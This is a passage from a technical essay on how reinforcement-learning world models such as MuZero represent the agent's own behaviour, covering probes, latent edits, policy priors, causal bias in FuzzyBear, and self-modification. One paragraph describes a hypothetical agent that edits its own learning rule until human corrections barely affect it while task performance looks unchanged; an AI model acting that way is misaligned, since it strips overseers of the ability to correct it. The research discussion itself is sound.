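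Probes also need a baseline, because a probe may compute the answer from information in the input. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted the agent's own future behaviour, specifically whether it would later step onto each square of the board and from which direction. Probes that used the agent's internal state did far better than probes that used the board directly, so the network had already done most of the computation needed for the prediction.

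Even if a probe can recover information from a world model, planning may not use it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four world models on PushT, a task that involves pushing a block into place. Scores for linear probes of the state and the actions differed by about 0.03 or less across the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But agents that planned with the models succeeded between 49% and 93% of the time, so the probes did not detect what made the best model so much more useful.

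A fact is *used* if changing it in the latent state changes the model's predictions or the agent's choices to match. Bush and colleagues tested this in Sokoban levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never steps here" to the squares of the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random vectors of similar size had this effect in about 30% of cases, with wide variation. Similar edits to the planned path of a box worked less well, in 56–81% of cases.

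Almost any large edit to a network changes something, so a test should check that the output changes in the way the edit intended. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set this stricter standard for world models. They trained a model to predict the motion of two colliding objects, edited its internal state once to change one object's velocity, and let the model run for 12 steps without further input. An edit passed only if it shifted the predicted motion to the intended new course, left unrelated quantities alone and did better than random or wrongly aimed edits. Edits to velocity passed, but edits to position failed the checks for unwanted side effects.

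For the workshop agent, the equivalent test would be to change "arm working" to "arm jammed" in the latent state and run the model forward. The model should predict that servicing fails now and at every later step, and a planner that relies on it should stop choosing to service. If only the next prediction changes, the model's use of the fact is much more limited.

### Hard cases

A thermostat's electronics warm its own sensor. Suppose they always add 1.5 degrees, so the factory sets the device to subtract 1.5 from each reading. The thermostat now controls the room's temperature correctly because a fact about itself is built into a fixed correction, but no quantity inside it tracks the warming. If the electronics start to run hotter, it still subtracts 1.5 degrees.

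A fancier thermostat might estimate its own heat from how long its screen has been lit. That estimate varies, so a probe could recover it. Forcing it to zero would make the thermostat overestimate the room temperature and let the room get cold, so the thermostat also uses the estimate. This is a complete case of a system using a self-relevant variable, though nobody would say the thermostat has a concept of self. The grades measure what a system does with a particular fact about itself, and they are fairly easy to meet.

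Some theories require even less. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The beliefs may be trivial, and the observer supplies the interpretation. The theorem gives a model of the environment even when the system is regulating its own internal state. So a thermostat's success does not show which grade it has reached, or that it models itself at all.

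A robot's world model may include the robot's own arm. The video game Breakout is a simpler case, in which the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the game and could read the paddle's position almost perfectly from both. This result is weak by itself, because a probe on the raw pixels did almost as well. The result for the ball's horizontal position is stronger, because the pixel probe failed completely while the probes on the models scored 0.81 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Zhang then shifted one model's internal state along the direction that encodes the paddle, which changed the model's predictions about 16 times as much as an equal shift along the direction for the ball. The model evidently relies on the paddle, although Zhang measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted paddle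 moved to the right place.

But the paddle is usually counted as part of the environment. It moves by the same rule whoever is playing, so a model of that rule contains nothing about which moves this agent tends to make. Likewise, a world model that includes a robot's arm represents the robot's body but contains little about the agent's behaviour, parameters or vulnerabilities. If a worn joint in the arm made the robot fail at certain tasks, however, the model would need to represent the wear as well as the position.

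A network can predict its own next action without having a model of its policy. Every policy network outputs probabilities for its next action, and these are perfectly accurate because the agent draws its action from them, but the network is only carrying out the policy. The same problem comes up in research on whether language models can report on themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models predicted features of their own answers better than other models could. A model could do this by self-simulation, computing the answer internally and reading the feature off it, without a separate representation of how it tends to behave. MuZero's policy prior differs from both cases because it predicts the choices of a search that uses the prior itself.

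A better sign is that a network treats its own actions differently from other events. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) notes that a language model in its initial training predicts text it cannot influence, so that training doesn't reward it for recognising its own output. After further training, models react to text they have produced, and their next-word predictions become markedly more concentrated. Whether the network produced the text therefore affects what it does, but that fact contains much less information than a description of the policy.

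The Sokoban agent's planned moves pass the test for use, but the test is harder to interpret when it is applied to behaviour. A representation of a future move could be a forecast or an intention. Editing it makes the agent carry out the new move, so the edited representation comes true and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A representation of a jammed arm avoids this ambiguity because editing it from "jammed" to "working" doesn't free the arm. The agent's futile attempts to service the machine then show that it was relying on the representation as information.

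### Two meanings of "self-predictive"

The term "self-predictive" has two meanings. In most of the literature on learned representations, "self" refers to the representation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, it refers to the agent, which predicts its own actions and so has a model of the joint process.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, give the technical definition. An encoder φ turns a history h into a latent state z = φ(h). It is self-predictive if the latent state and the next action a are enough to predict the expected reward and the next latent state z′:

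$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a] = R(\varphi(h), a), \qquad \Pr(z' \mid h, a) = P(z' \mid \varphi(h), a)$$

In the workshop, an encoder that outputs 1 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one meets both conditions. An encoder that always outputs 0 predicts its own next output perfectly but cannot predict reward, because running the machine earns 9 in one state and 2 in the other. The conditions take the action as an input and don't involve the agent's policy, so an encoder can be self-predictive in this sense without containing any information about what the agent will do.

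Some self-predictive models do not take the action as an input. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses a predictor that goes from one latent state to the next under a fixed policy. Its predictions average over the actions the agent takes, so the policy becomes part of the predicted dynamics. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, work out how leaving out the action affects which features the representation keeps.

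An agent can either leave a lamp as it is or flip it, and the lamp's persistence is scored as +1 under the first action and −1 under the second. In the analysis by Khetarpal and colleagues, a predictor that ignores the action ranks features by the square of their average persistence. If the agent picks its actions at random, the lamp's average is 0, so this predictor drops the lamp first when it has limited space. A predictor that receives the action ranks features by the average of the squares, which is 1 for the lamp, so it keeps the lamp. If the agent instead leaves the lamp alone nine times out of ten, the average persistence rises to 0.8 and its square to 0.64, so the predictor that ignores the action may now keep the lamp too, although only the agent's habit has changed and not how the lamp works.

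The proofs need strong assumptions, including that every transition is equally likely in both directions. Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely satisfy these assumptions. In their experiments with neural networks, the representation trained with actions as inputs performed better overall. MuZero's model also takes actions as inputs, but Ni and colleagues classify it as trained to predict rewards and values, not its own next latent state.

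## What MuZero's model contains of the agent's own behaviour

MuZero's model contains information about what MuZero tends to do, even though it takes actions as inputs and so does not have to predict them. Some of this information is there by design, because MuZero trains its network to predict its own choices to reduce the computation needed for planning. The rest is a side effect of learning from its own experience, and it distorts the model's reward predictions when the environment is partly random.

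### How MuZero chooses a move

Schrittwieser and colleagues build MuZero from three functions, all parts of one neural network:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state. In Go it receives the last eight board positions, and in Atari video games the last 32 frames along with the agent's last 32 actions.
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.
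- The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a value and a probability for each action. These probabilities are the policy prior.

In symbols,

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

where o stands for observations and k counts imagined steps. MuZero applies h once per move, to real observations. From there on it plans entirely with latent states.

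The planning method is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined action sequences. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows actions down the tree until it reaches a state that is not yet in it. There it calls g and f once, adds the new state, and passes the predicted rewards and value back up the path. Every action on the path then updates its visit count N and its average value Q, which MuZero rescales to lie between 0 and 1. At each state the search picks the action

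$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

where P is the policy prior and c is a number that starts at 1.25 and rises slowly as visits accumulate. The first term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second favours actions that have a high prior and few visits.

The prior strongly influences which moves this rule selects. Suppose there are two moves, and the search has tried only one of them, with an average value of 0.5. If the untried move has a prior of 0.5, the search tries it on the third simulation. If its prior is 0.01, the search doesn't try it until about the 1,600th. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, so it would never try the second move unless the random noise it adds to the prior during training raised that move's prior enough.

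When the search ends, MuZero samples its real action according to the visit counts. The search policy is the share of visits each action received.

### A forecast of its own search

MuZero trains on stored stretches of its own games. It encodes one stored position, runs the model forward for K = 5 steps using the actions it really took, and compares the predictions at each step with three targets:

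$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k) \,\right] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here u is the reward MuZero observed, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The value target z is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is ten steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of what follows. The policy target π is the search policy at that later moment.

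When k = 3, the network has the position at move t and the next three actions, and it has to predict how a search at move t + 3 would divide its visits. That search makes up to 800 calls to the network and starts from observations the network does not yet have, but the policy prior has to match its result in a single step from the latent state. The prior is therefore a forecast of the agent's own future search. During planning, MuZero relies on the same forecast in branches it never plays, where no later search corrects it.

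The forecast lags slightly behind the agent's current behaviour. In board games, MuZero trains on its latest million games, many of them played by earlier versions of the network, so the targets reflect a mixture of recent versions. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches the old positions again with the latest network and uses the new results in 80% of its updates.

How well the prior predicts the search depends on the game. In Atari, MuZero still played well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation, which means acting on the prior alone. They suggest that the network had internalised the benefits of search. In Go, longer searches continued to add a lot of strength throughout training, so the prior falls well short of the search there. The prior also changes when it is computed from an imagined state. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and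 colleagues trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, and compared the prior from an imagined state with the prior from the real observation of the same moment. The two generally differed more as the number of imagined steps grew. The difference was usually larger in games from early in training, whose positions the finished agent rarely sees.

MuZero's predictions of its own moves also contain some of what it learns about a game's rules. Its predecessor AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and removed illegal moves throughout the search tree, but MuZero removes them only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. If the search does try an illegal move there, the dynamics function still returns a latent state. Guei and colleagues added a decoder that turns latent states back into boards.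 In Gomoku, where players try to line up five stones, the decoded board was blurry after a move onto an occupied point. The network has no separate output for illegal moves, so moves that the rules forbid and moves that MuZero never chooses both just have a low prior.

The forecast also tends to be self-fulfilling. When two moves have the same average value, the selection rule picks the one with the larger P/(1 + N), so visits end up roughly in proportion to the prior. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and 50 simulations, the moves get about 40 and 10 visits, and the next training target is again 0.8 and 0.2. A habit that makes no difference to reward can therefore persist through training.

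### The opponent as a copy of the agent

In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero learns by playing against itself. Its search tree alternates between its own moves and its opponent's, and the same function f supplies the prior for both. MuZero has no separate model of the opponent, so it predicts the opponent's reply by predicting what it would do in the opponent's position. Guei and colleagues found that its errors in Go and Gomoku were larger for the second player's moves than for the first player's.

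Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, tested how much MuZero depends on this arrangement. They trained chess agents on recorded games by other players, so their prior predicts those players' moves rather than those of the agent's own search. In the usual two-player form, the model receives both sides' moves. In what they call single-player chess, it receives only one side's moves, and the opponent's reply becomes part of the environment's response. MuZero's performance collapsed in single-player chess because its dynamics function returns one next state for each action, while an opponent can reply in many ways. When Ozair and colleagues added discrete codes to the model to represent the possible replies, it played single-player chess as well as MuZero plays the two-player form.

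In two-player games, then, MuZero's model of the environment is incomplete without its policy prior. The rules determine what each move does to the board, but which move the opponent will make depends on the opponent. MuZero predicts that move with the same policy prior it uses to predict its own, so its model doesn't represent an opponent who plays very differently from MuZero.

### Where the forecast falls on the scale

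MuZero's likely next action is clearly recoverable from the latent state, because the prediction function that reads it out is small, with one or two convolutional layers followed by a single fully connected layer. The search also uses this prediction, in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Suppose an imagined action leads to a state with a good move worth 1 and a bad move worth 0, and the prior assigns the bad move a probability of 0.88. If the search starts with the more probable move, the selection rule sends the first seven visits to the bad move, so the state's average value is 0. The average rises to 0.65 after 20 visits and 0.86 after 50. With few visits, the search values the state according to what the agent will probably do there. As visits accumulate, the value approaches that of the best available move, and the prior only guides which move the search tries first. States deep in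 the tree get few visits, so the prior matters most as a prediction there.

The agent's behaviour is mostly implicit in MuZero's value estimates. Like any values, they depend on the agent's later moves, but f computes both v and p from the latent state, so overwriting p to favour a different move would not change v. The only way to use the model to work out what a position would be worth if the agent dropped one of its habits is to search through the alternatives one at a time. How well that works depends on whether the model is accurate about things the agent does not usually do.

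### A model that is accurate where the agent goes

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, saving each agent at many points in training. For a given state and sequence of actions, they added up the discounted rewards from the real game and compared the total with the model's prediction. The comparison leaves out MuZero's value function, so it tests only the representation and dynamics functions.

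MuZero's model was first tested on the agent's own behaviour policy. Its errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily with the horizon. The longest horizons were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths used in training. Training on a loss derived from value equivalence had therefore not produced a value-equivalent model, even for the one policy the agent was following.

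Next they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to grow stronger during training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less random.

He and colleagues also tested models from different stages of the same agent's training on policies from each stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the policies differ little in reward over five steps. He and colleagues point out that if a model does not predict that a better policy is better, planning with a deeper search in that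 model will not find it.

The experiments tested how much this matters by having the agents plan with and without the policy prior. Without it, every action had the same prior, so the policy did not guide the search. The experiments also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that only the model could contribute, and repeated the searches with the true game in place of the learned model. Without the prior, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning did modestly better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never beat it in Breakout.

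Random play is a severe test for a learned model because it quickly leads to situations the agent never visits, where the model is weakest, whereas the true game is equally accurate everywhere. MuZero's normal search has a value network and does not need random play. But this handicap is the same under both priors, and removing the prior generally hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true game, except in Breakout.

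The behaviour policy determines which action sequences enter the training data, and the model becomes accurate on those sequences. The policy prior learns to predict the same behaviour, so it guides the search towards sequences the model was trained on. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the learned prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual behaviour than with uniform priors, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller.

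The policy prior thus gives MuZero some crude information about the reliability of its own model, although nobody designed it to. A low prior can mean that the move is illegal, that earlier searches rejected it, or that the agent has hardly ever tried it. The search treats all three cases alike, so it cannot distinguish an excellent move that MuZero has never tried from a blunder.

He et al. suspect that MuZero's model mainly helps the network represent values and policies well, and that its ability to discover better behaviour through planning is limited. Their evidence comes from three fairly simple games. In Go, Schrittwieser et al. found that the learned model matched a perfect simulator even in searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. Guei et al. found that more simulations kept helping in Go and Gomoku, but that scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once searches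 ran to thousands of simulations. All of those searches used the agent's policy prior, so they don't show how well the Go model would perform without it.

### When habits look like facts about the world

The errors that He and colleagues measured come from missing data, and more varied experience would shrink them. Chance causes another error, which no amount of data from the same policy removes. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) show this in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* with a task called FuzzyBear. The agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. It sees which bear it is, then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly and 0 for running away.

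MuZero's model receives the current observation and a list of actions, but not what the agent would see after each action. It must therefore predict the reward for "visit the forest, then hug" without knowing which bear turned up. If a teddy bear and a grizzly are equally likely, and hugging them earns 1 and −0.5 respectively, the correct prediction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But suppose the training data come from an agent that hugs teddy bears and runs from grizzlies. Every hug in the data then earns a reward of 1, so the model learns to predict about 1 for visiting the forest and hugging.

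The formula shows where the agent's behaviour comes in. Write s₀ for the start, s₁ for the bear, a₀ for visiting, a₁ for hugging and r for the reward. A model that fits the data perfectly predicts the average reward among the recorded cases with those actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s_0,a_0,a_1] = \sum_{s_1} p(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0,a_1)\; \mathbb{E}[r \mid s_1,a_1]$$

The first factor is the probability of each bear given that the agent went on to hug it. By Bayes' rule,

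$$p(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0,a_1) = \frac{p(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'} p(s_1' \mid s_0,a_0)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1')}$$

and π is the behaviour policy. It cancels only if the agent is equally likely to hug either bear. Otherwise the action is evidence about the bear, and the model includes that evidence in its prediction. For a planner this is a mistake, because deciding to hug does not turn a grizzly into a teddy bear.

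The mistake matters once the agent has an alternative. In a second version of the task, it can stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Visiting the forest earns at most 0.5, even for an agent that always treats the bears correctly, so it should stay at home. What it does instead depends on its past habits:

| Hugs teddy bears | Hugs grizzlies | Real average reward in the forest | Model's value for "visit, then hug" | Planner's choice |
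|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | Home |
| 90% | 30% | 0.375 | 0.625 | Forest |
| 90% | 10% | 0.425 | 0.85 | Forest |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 | Forest |

The planner makes the wrong choice if the agent was more than 2.75 times as likely to hug a teddy bear as a grizzly in the past. The better the agent's past behaviour, the more the model overestimates the value of the forest. Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the ideal model for each of 500 randomly generated policies.

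This is a pure case of an absorbed fact. How the agent treats bears changes the model's prediction from 0.25 to 1, but nothing in the model represents that behaviour, so the prediction looks like a property of forests. Suau and colleagues' maze agents had a related problem, because their own routes created the correlation that misled them.

The model is still right about the agent's own policy. The agent in the third row hugs half of the bears it meets, and the model assigns 0.85 to each hug and 0 to each escape, which averages to the true 0.425. The model is wrong only about policies that differ from the agent's own, such as hugging every bear. Rezende and colleagues accordingly list this kind of model as correct when the environment is deterministic or when the agent uses it only to simulate the policy that produced the data. Neither condition holds when the agent plans in an environment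 with chance events, because planning means looking for a different policy.

MuZero did better on the task than this analysis suggests. Its value estimate after "visit the forest" alone is correct, at 0.5 for a well-behaved agent, and the inflated value appears only one action later. A short search relies mostly on the first estimate, but a deeper search gives more weight to the second, so searching longer can make the choice worse. The policy prior also helps somewhat by steering the search away from the forest branch, unless the agent already usually visits the forest. With an exhaustive search, Rezende and colleagues found that the model's errors led the agent to choose wrongly at a depth of three or more. In MiniPacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts, agents that planned with such a model scored visibly lower than agents with a corrected one.

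### Using the agent's intentions as evidence

One correction is to compute what would happen if the agent hugged regardless of what it saw. In the notation of causal inference, this replaces the probability of the bear given the hug with its probability before the hug:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s_0, do(a_0), do(a_1)] = \sum_{s_1} p(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\; \mathbb{E}[r \mid s_1,a_1]$$

The policy no longer appears in the calculation, and the answer, 0.25, is correct. But a planner that uses this number still undervalues the forest, because it can only consider plans fixed in advance. Always hugging earns 0.25 and always running earns 0, while an agent that looks at the bear first can earn 0.5.

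Rezende and colleagues therefore give the model one extra piece of information at each step, chosen so that what the agent has seen can affect its action only through that information. Their simplest choice is the intended action. The agent forms an intention based on what it has seen and usually carries it out, but occasionally acts at random instead. They record both the intention and the action, and train the model to predict the next intention and what follows from each combination of intention and action.

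Once the intention is known, the action gives no further information about the bear, because any remaining difference between intention and action is random. For an agent that treats bears sensibly, the planner now predicts that after entering the forest, the agent will intend to hug with probability 0.5, in which case hugging gives a reward of 1. With probability 0.5 it will intend to run, in which case running gives 0 and hugging would give −0.5. The value of the forest is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the agent stays at home.

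In this model the agent's own inclination is an explicit variable, and the planner uses it as information about the world, much as a driver who finds their foot already on the brake can infer that something is in the road. This works even if the agent has bad habits. If it tends to approach grizzlies and run from teddy bears, the planner can learn to do the opposite of what the agent is inclined to do.

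The model still cannot distinguish situations in which the agent has the same intentions. If the agent has always intended to hug every bear, the intention carries no information, and the planner values the forest at 0.25 even though looking first would earn 0.5. The agent also has to act against its intentions sometimes, or the data will contain no examples of what happens when it does. Rezende and colleagues saw this in a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right. The corrected model predicted food on about half of its imagined visits, as it should, while the uncorrected model was too optimistic. Later in training, as the agent's behaviour became less random, the corrected model became too optimistic as well. They note that forcing some exploration prevents this.

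Rezende and colleagues added intentions to MuZero without a new predictor, because its policy network already predicts what the agent will be inclined to do. Standard MuZero uses this network's output to guide its search. They used it instead as the probabilities of the intentions, which their planner treats as events it does not control, just as a world model treats everything else in the environment.

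### Versions of MuZero for chance events

Later versions of MuZero solve the problem differently, by letting the model represent the chance event itself. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each transition in two. The action leads to an "afterstate", and a chance outcome then leads to the next state. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after one player has moved but before the other rolls the dice. The search tree has extra nodes at the afterstates, where the search samples an outcome according to learned probabilities.

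The model learns the outcomes without labels. Schrittwieser, a co-author, explains in a 2022 blog post that during training a separate encoder assigns the next observation one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns how likely each code is. The model learned a single outcome for Go, which is correct for a game without chance, and 21 outcomes for backgammon, the number of different rolls of two dice. Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as MuZero did and was much stronger at 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random.

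In the forest example, this design should give teddy bears one code and grizzlies another. Once the model has the code, a later hug reveals nothing more about the bear, so the reward prediction no longer depends on the behaviour policy. Neither paper tests this combination, which works only if the codes capture everything about the outcome that affects both the agent's choice and its reward. If the agent recognises grizzlies by a detail that the codes omit, its habits will affect the prediction again. Rezende and colleagues give a similar warning about a version of their own method that sorts observations into clusters. Ozair and colleagues train their chess codes to be detailed enough to rebuild the next position, but these codes must meet the same condition. Their method needs no record of anyone's intentions, so it can learn from other players' games.

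Random outcomes also create a problem for MuZero's loss function. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, call a loss calibrated if minimising it leads to a correct model whenever the network can represent one. They prove that MuZero's loss is not calibrated for models that sample their predictions. An earlier, similar result in *λ-models* (2023) shows that the loss remains biased even when the network can learn the correct model.

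Suppose that 70% of the bears are teddy bears, and that meeting a teddy bear is worth 1 and meeting a grizzly 0. In training, the model samples an imagined bear, and the loss is the squared difference between its value and the value of the bear that the agent really met. A perfect model imagines a teddy bear 70% of the time, but its bear and the real one are independent, so they differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases and the average loss is 0.42. A model that always imagines a teddy bear is wrong only when the real bear is a grizzly, so its loss is 0.30. Training therefore favours a model in which grizzlies do not exist. In general, Voelcker and colleagues show, the loss adds an unwanted penalty to the error that it should measure:

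$$\text{expected loss} = \text{squared error of the average value} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{model}}(V) + \text{constant}$$

The middle term is the variance of the values that the model's own samples produce. One can estimate it by drawing several samples, and Voelcker and colleagues subtract it from the loss. In the example, this lowers the perfect model's loss from 0.42 to 0.21 and leaves the other model's at 0.30, so the perfect model now has the lower loss.

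The subtraction does not fix the value function, which MuZero trains with the same loss. Even with a perfect model, an imagined teddy bear is compared with a real grizzly 30% of the time, so the values of both bears drift towards 0.7. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary method for learning the values. In 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where transitions were nearly deterministic. On simulated robots, it clearly helped a MuZero-style agent control a humanoid but made less difference for a dog.

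They note that Stochastic MuZero changed the model's architecture but kept the same value loss. It may be less affected than their analysis implies, because in training it uses the code for the outcome that occurred, so the predicted outcome and the real one should usually match. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its dynamics function is deterministic, so its predictions have no variance for the loss to penalise.

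Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under some continuity assumptions, a deterministic latent model can give the correct expected value one step ahead even when the environment is random. In the example, a single latent state worth 0.7 can represent both bears. FuzzyBear requires a second step, because the model must also predict the reward for a hug from that one latent state. In MuZero's training data, that reward depends on which bears the agent chose to hug.

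## When the agent's own parameters can change

Some agents, unlike a finished Go program, can act in ways that change how they will act later. Whether their models have to represent the change depends largely on what changes. It may be the network's weights or the controller's settings. Those settings determine how the agent turns the network's outputs into actions, for example how often it acts at random or how many simulations it runs per move. If the agent has a body, the change may also be to physical parameters such as motor strength and mass, which determine what each command achieves.

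Weights and settings can change separately. The coding agent in *SelfSearch* (2026) can rewrite its own instructions, its tools and the code that organises its work, but it cannot change the language model it runs on or that model's generation settings.

### Why training ignores weight updates

Suppose a weight update makes the workshop agent start servicing worn machines, which raises the value of a good machine from 11 to 12. Further training then moves the model's prediction from 11 to 12. Each prediction is correct for the policy the agent has at the time. Training doesn't require the model to predict the update, because the update normally comes after the episode whose rewards the model is predicting. Some algorithms also update during an episode, but each update is small and hardly affects the remaining rewards. A model can therefore be value equivalent at every stage of training without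 containing any information about how the agent will change next.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) do not count this kind of learning as self-modification. They define a policy as a rule that takes the agent's entire history as input, so the procedure for updating the weights is part of the policy, and the policy stays the same while the agent learns.

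Weight updates matter when the agent keeps learning during the period it plans over. Suppose an agent has one long life instead of many episodes. It gets a reward of 1 a day using a method it knows. With a discount factor of 0.5, carrying on is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. It could instead spend a day practising a new method. It would get no reward that day, but practising would change its weights so that it got 3 a day from then on. Practising is therefore worth 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. A model that assumes fixed weights predicts that the agent will be as bad at the new method tomorrow as it is today and will go back to the old one. This makes practice worth only 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the agent never practises.

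Learning can also make an agent worse at learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) points out that deep networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new experience. It also describes a hypothetical agent that learns from both task reward and human corrections, and edits its own learning rule until the corrections have almost no effect. Its task performance looks unchanged. A model that only has to predict task reward can leave this change out, unless one of the policies being considered leads to a situation where the agent gets less reward because it can no longer learn.

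An agent can make useful changes to itself without predicting their effects, if something selects the changes by their results. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) studies networks that modify their own weights without needing a model of those changes. Selection favours the networks that perform well. On the cart-pole task, they improved faster than hill climbing, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. The paper attributes this to selection favouring good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies.

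### A shortcut that damages the controller

Changes to the controller can be much more abrupt. Suppose an agent can take a safe route with a reward of 8, or a shortcut that leads to two junctions. Each junction has one correct turn and one wrong one, and the agent knows which is which. It gets a reward of 10 if it makes both correct turns and nothing otherwise. Rewards are not discounted because the task is short. But taking the shortcut damages the agent's controller, so at each junction there is a 0.9 probability that a random turn replaces the agent's choice.

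The damaged agent makes each correct turn with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It makes both with probability 0.55² = 0.3025, so the shortcut is worth about 3.03, and the agent should take the safe route.

Whether a learned model leads the agent to do so depends on which actions its training log records. If the log records the turns the agent executed, the model learns the true rule that a correct turn always leads onwards, whether the agent chose it or the damage produced it. A planner that assumes it will execute its own choices then values the shortcut at 10 and takes it. If the log instead records the turns the agent intended, the model learns that an intended correct turn succeeds only 55% of the time, and the planner values the shortcut at 3.03 and takes the safe route.

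Neither model contains a flag for whether the agent's controller has changed. When the log records intended turns, the model doesn't need one, because the agent reaches the junctions only after the damage. The model can represent the failures as a property of the junctions, as if the floor there were slippery.

If we add a detour that gives a reward of −1 and leads to the same junctions without damaging the controller, it becomes the best option, with a value of 10 − 1 = 9. For an agent that intends both correct turns, the first junction now has a value of 10 with an intact controller and 3.03 with a damaged one. A value-equivalent model must represent these two situations with different latent states, so it must carry the flag from the shortcut to the junctions.

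Without the flag, the model gives the first junction a single value, which depends on how often the agent arrived there by each route during training:

| Arrivals by the detour | Model's value for the shortcut | Model's value for the detour | Planner's choice | Real value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.51 | 5.51 | Safe route | 8 |
| 90% | 9.30 | 8.30 | Shortcut | 3.03 |

The model always assigns the shortcut a value 1 higher than the detour's, because both lead to the same junction and the detour reduces the return by 1. So the planner never takes the detour, however much data the model has. It takes the shortcut once the detour accounts for more than about 71% of arrivals at the junction, so the mistake is more likely if the agent has mostly arrived undamaged in the past.

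If the log records executed turns, even a perfectly value-equivalent model can omit the flag. Any agent that executes both correct turns earns 10, damaged or not, so the flag doesn't change the value of any policy as executed. The damage affects only the step from the agent's choice to its action, which the model leaves out because it covers only what happens after the action.

A MuZero-style agent trained on executed turns would probably choose well with a shallow search and badly with a deeper one. In the version without the detour, its value estimate right after the shortcut comes from real outcomes, so it should be about 3.03. The estimate should rise to 5.5 after one correct turn, and the predicted reward after two is 10. The agent would therefore choose the safe route if its exhaustive search stopped right after the shortcut, but the shortcut if it searched two turns further. This is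 an inference from MuZero's training targets, but Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern in their forest task, where deeper searches led to worse choices.

### Whisky and gold

Leike and colleagues built a similar problem as a small gridworld. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and -1 for each step. A flask of whisky on the way gives a reward of 5, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent observes whether it has drunk the whisky.

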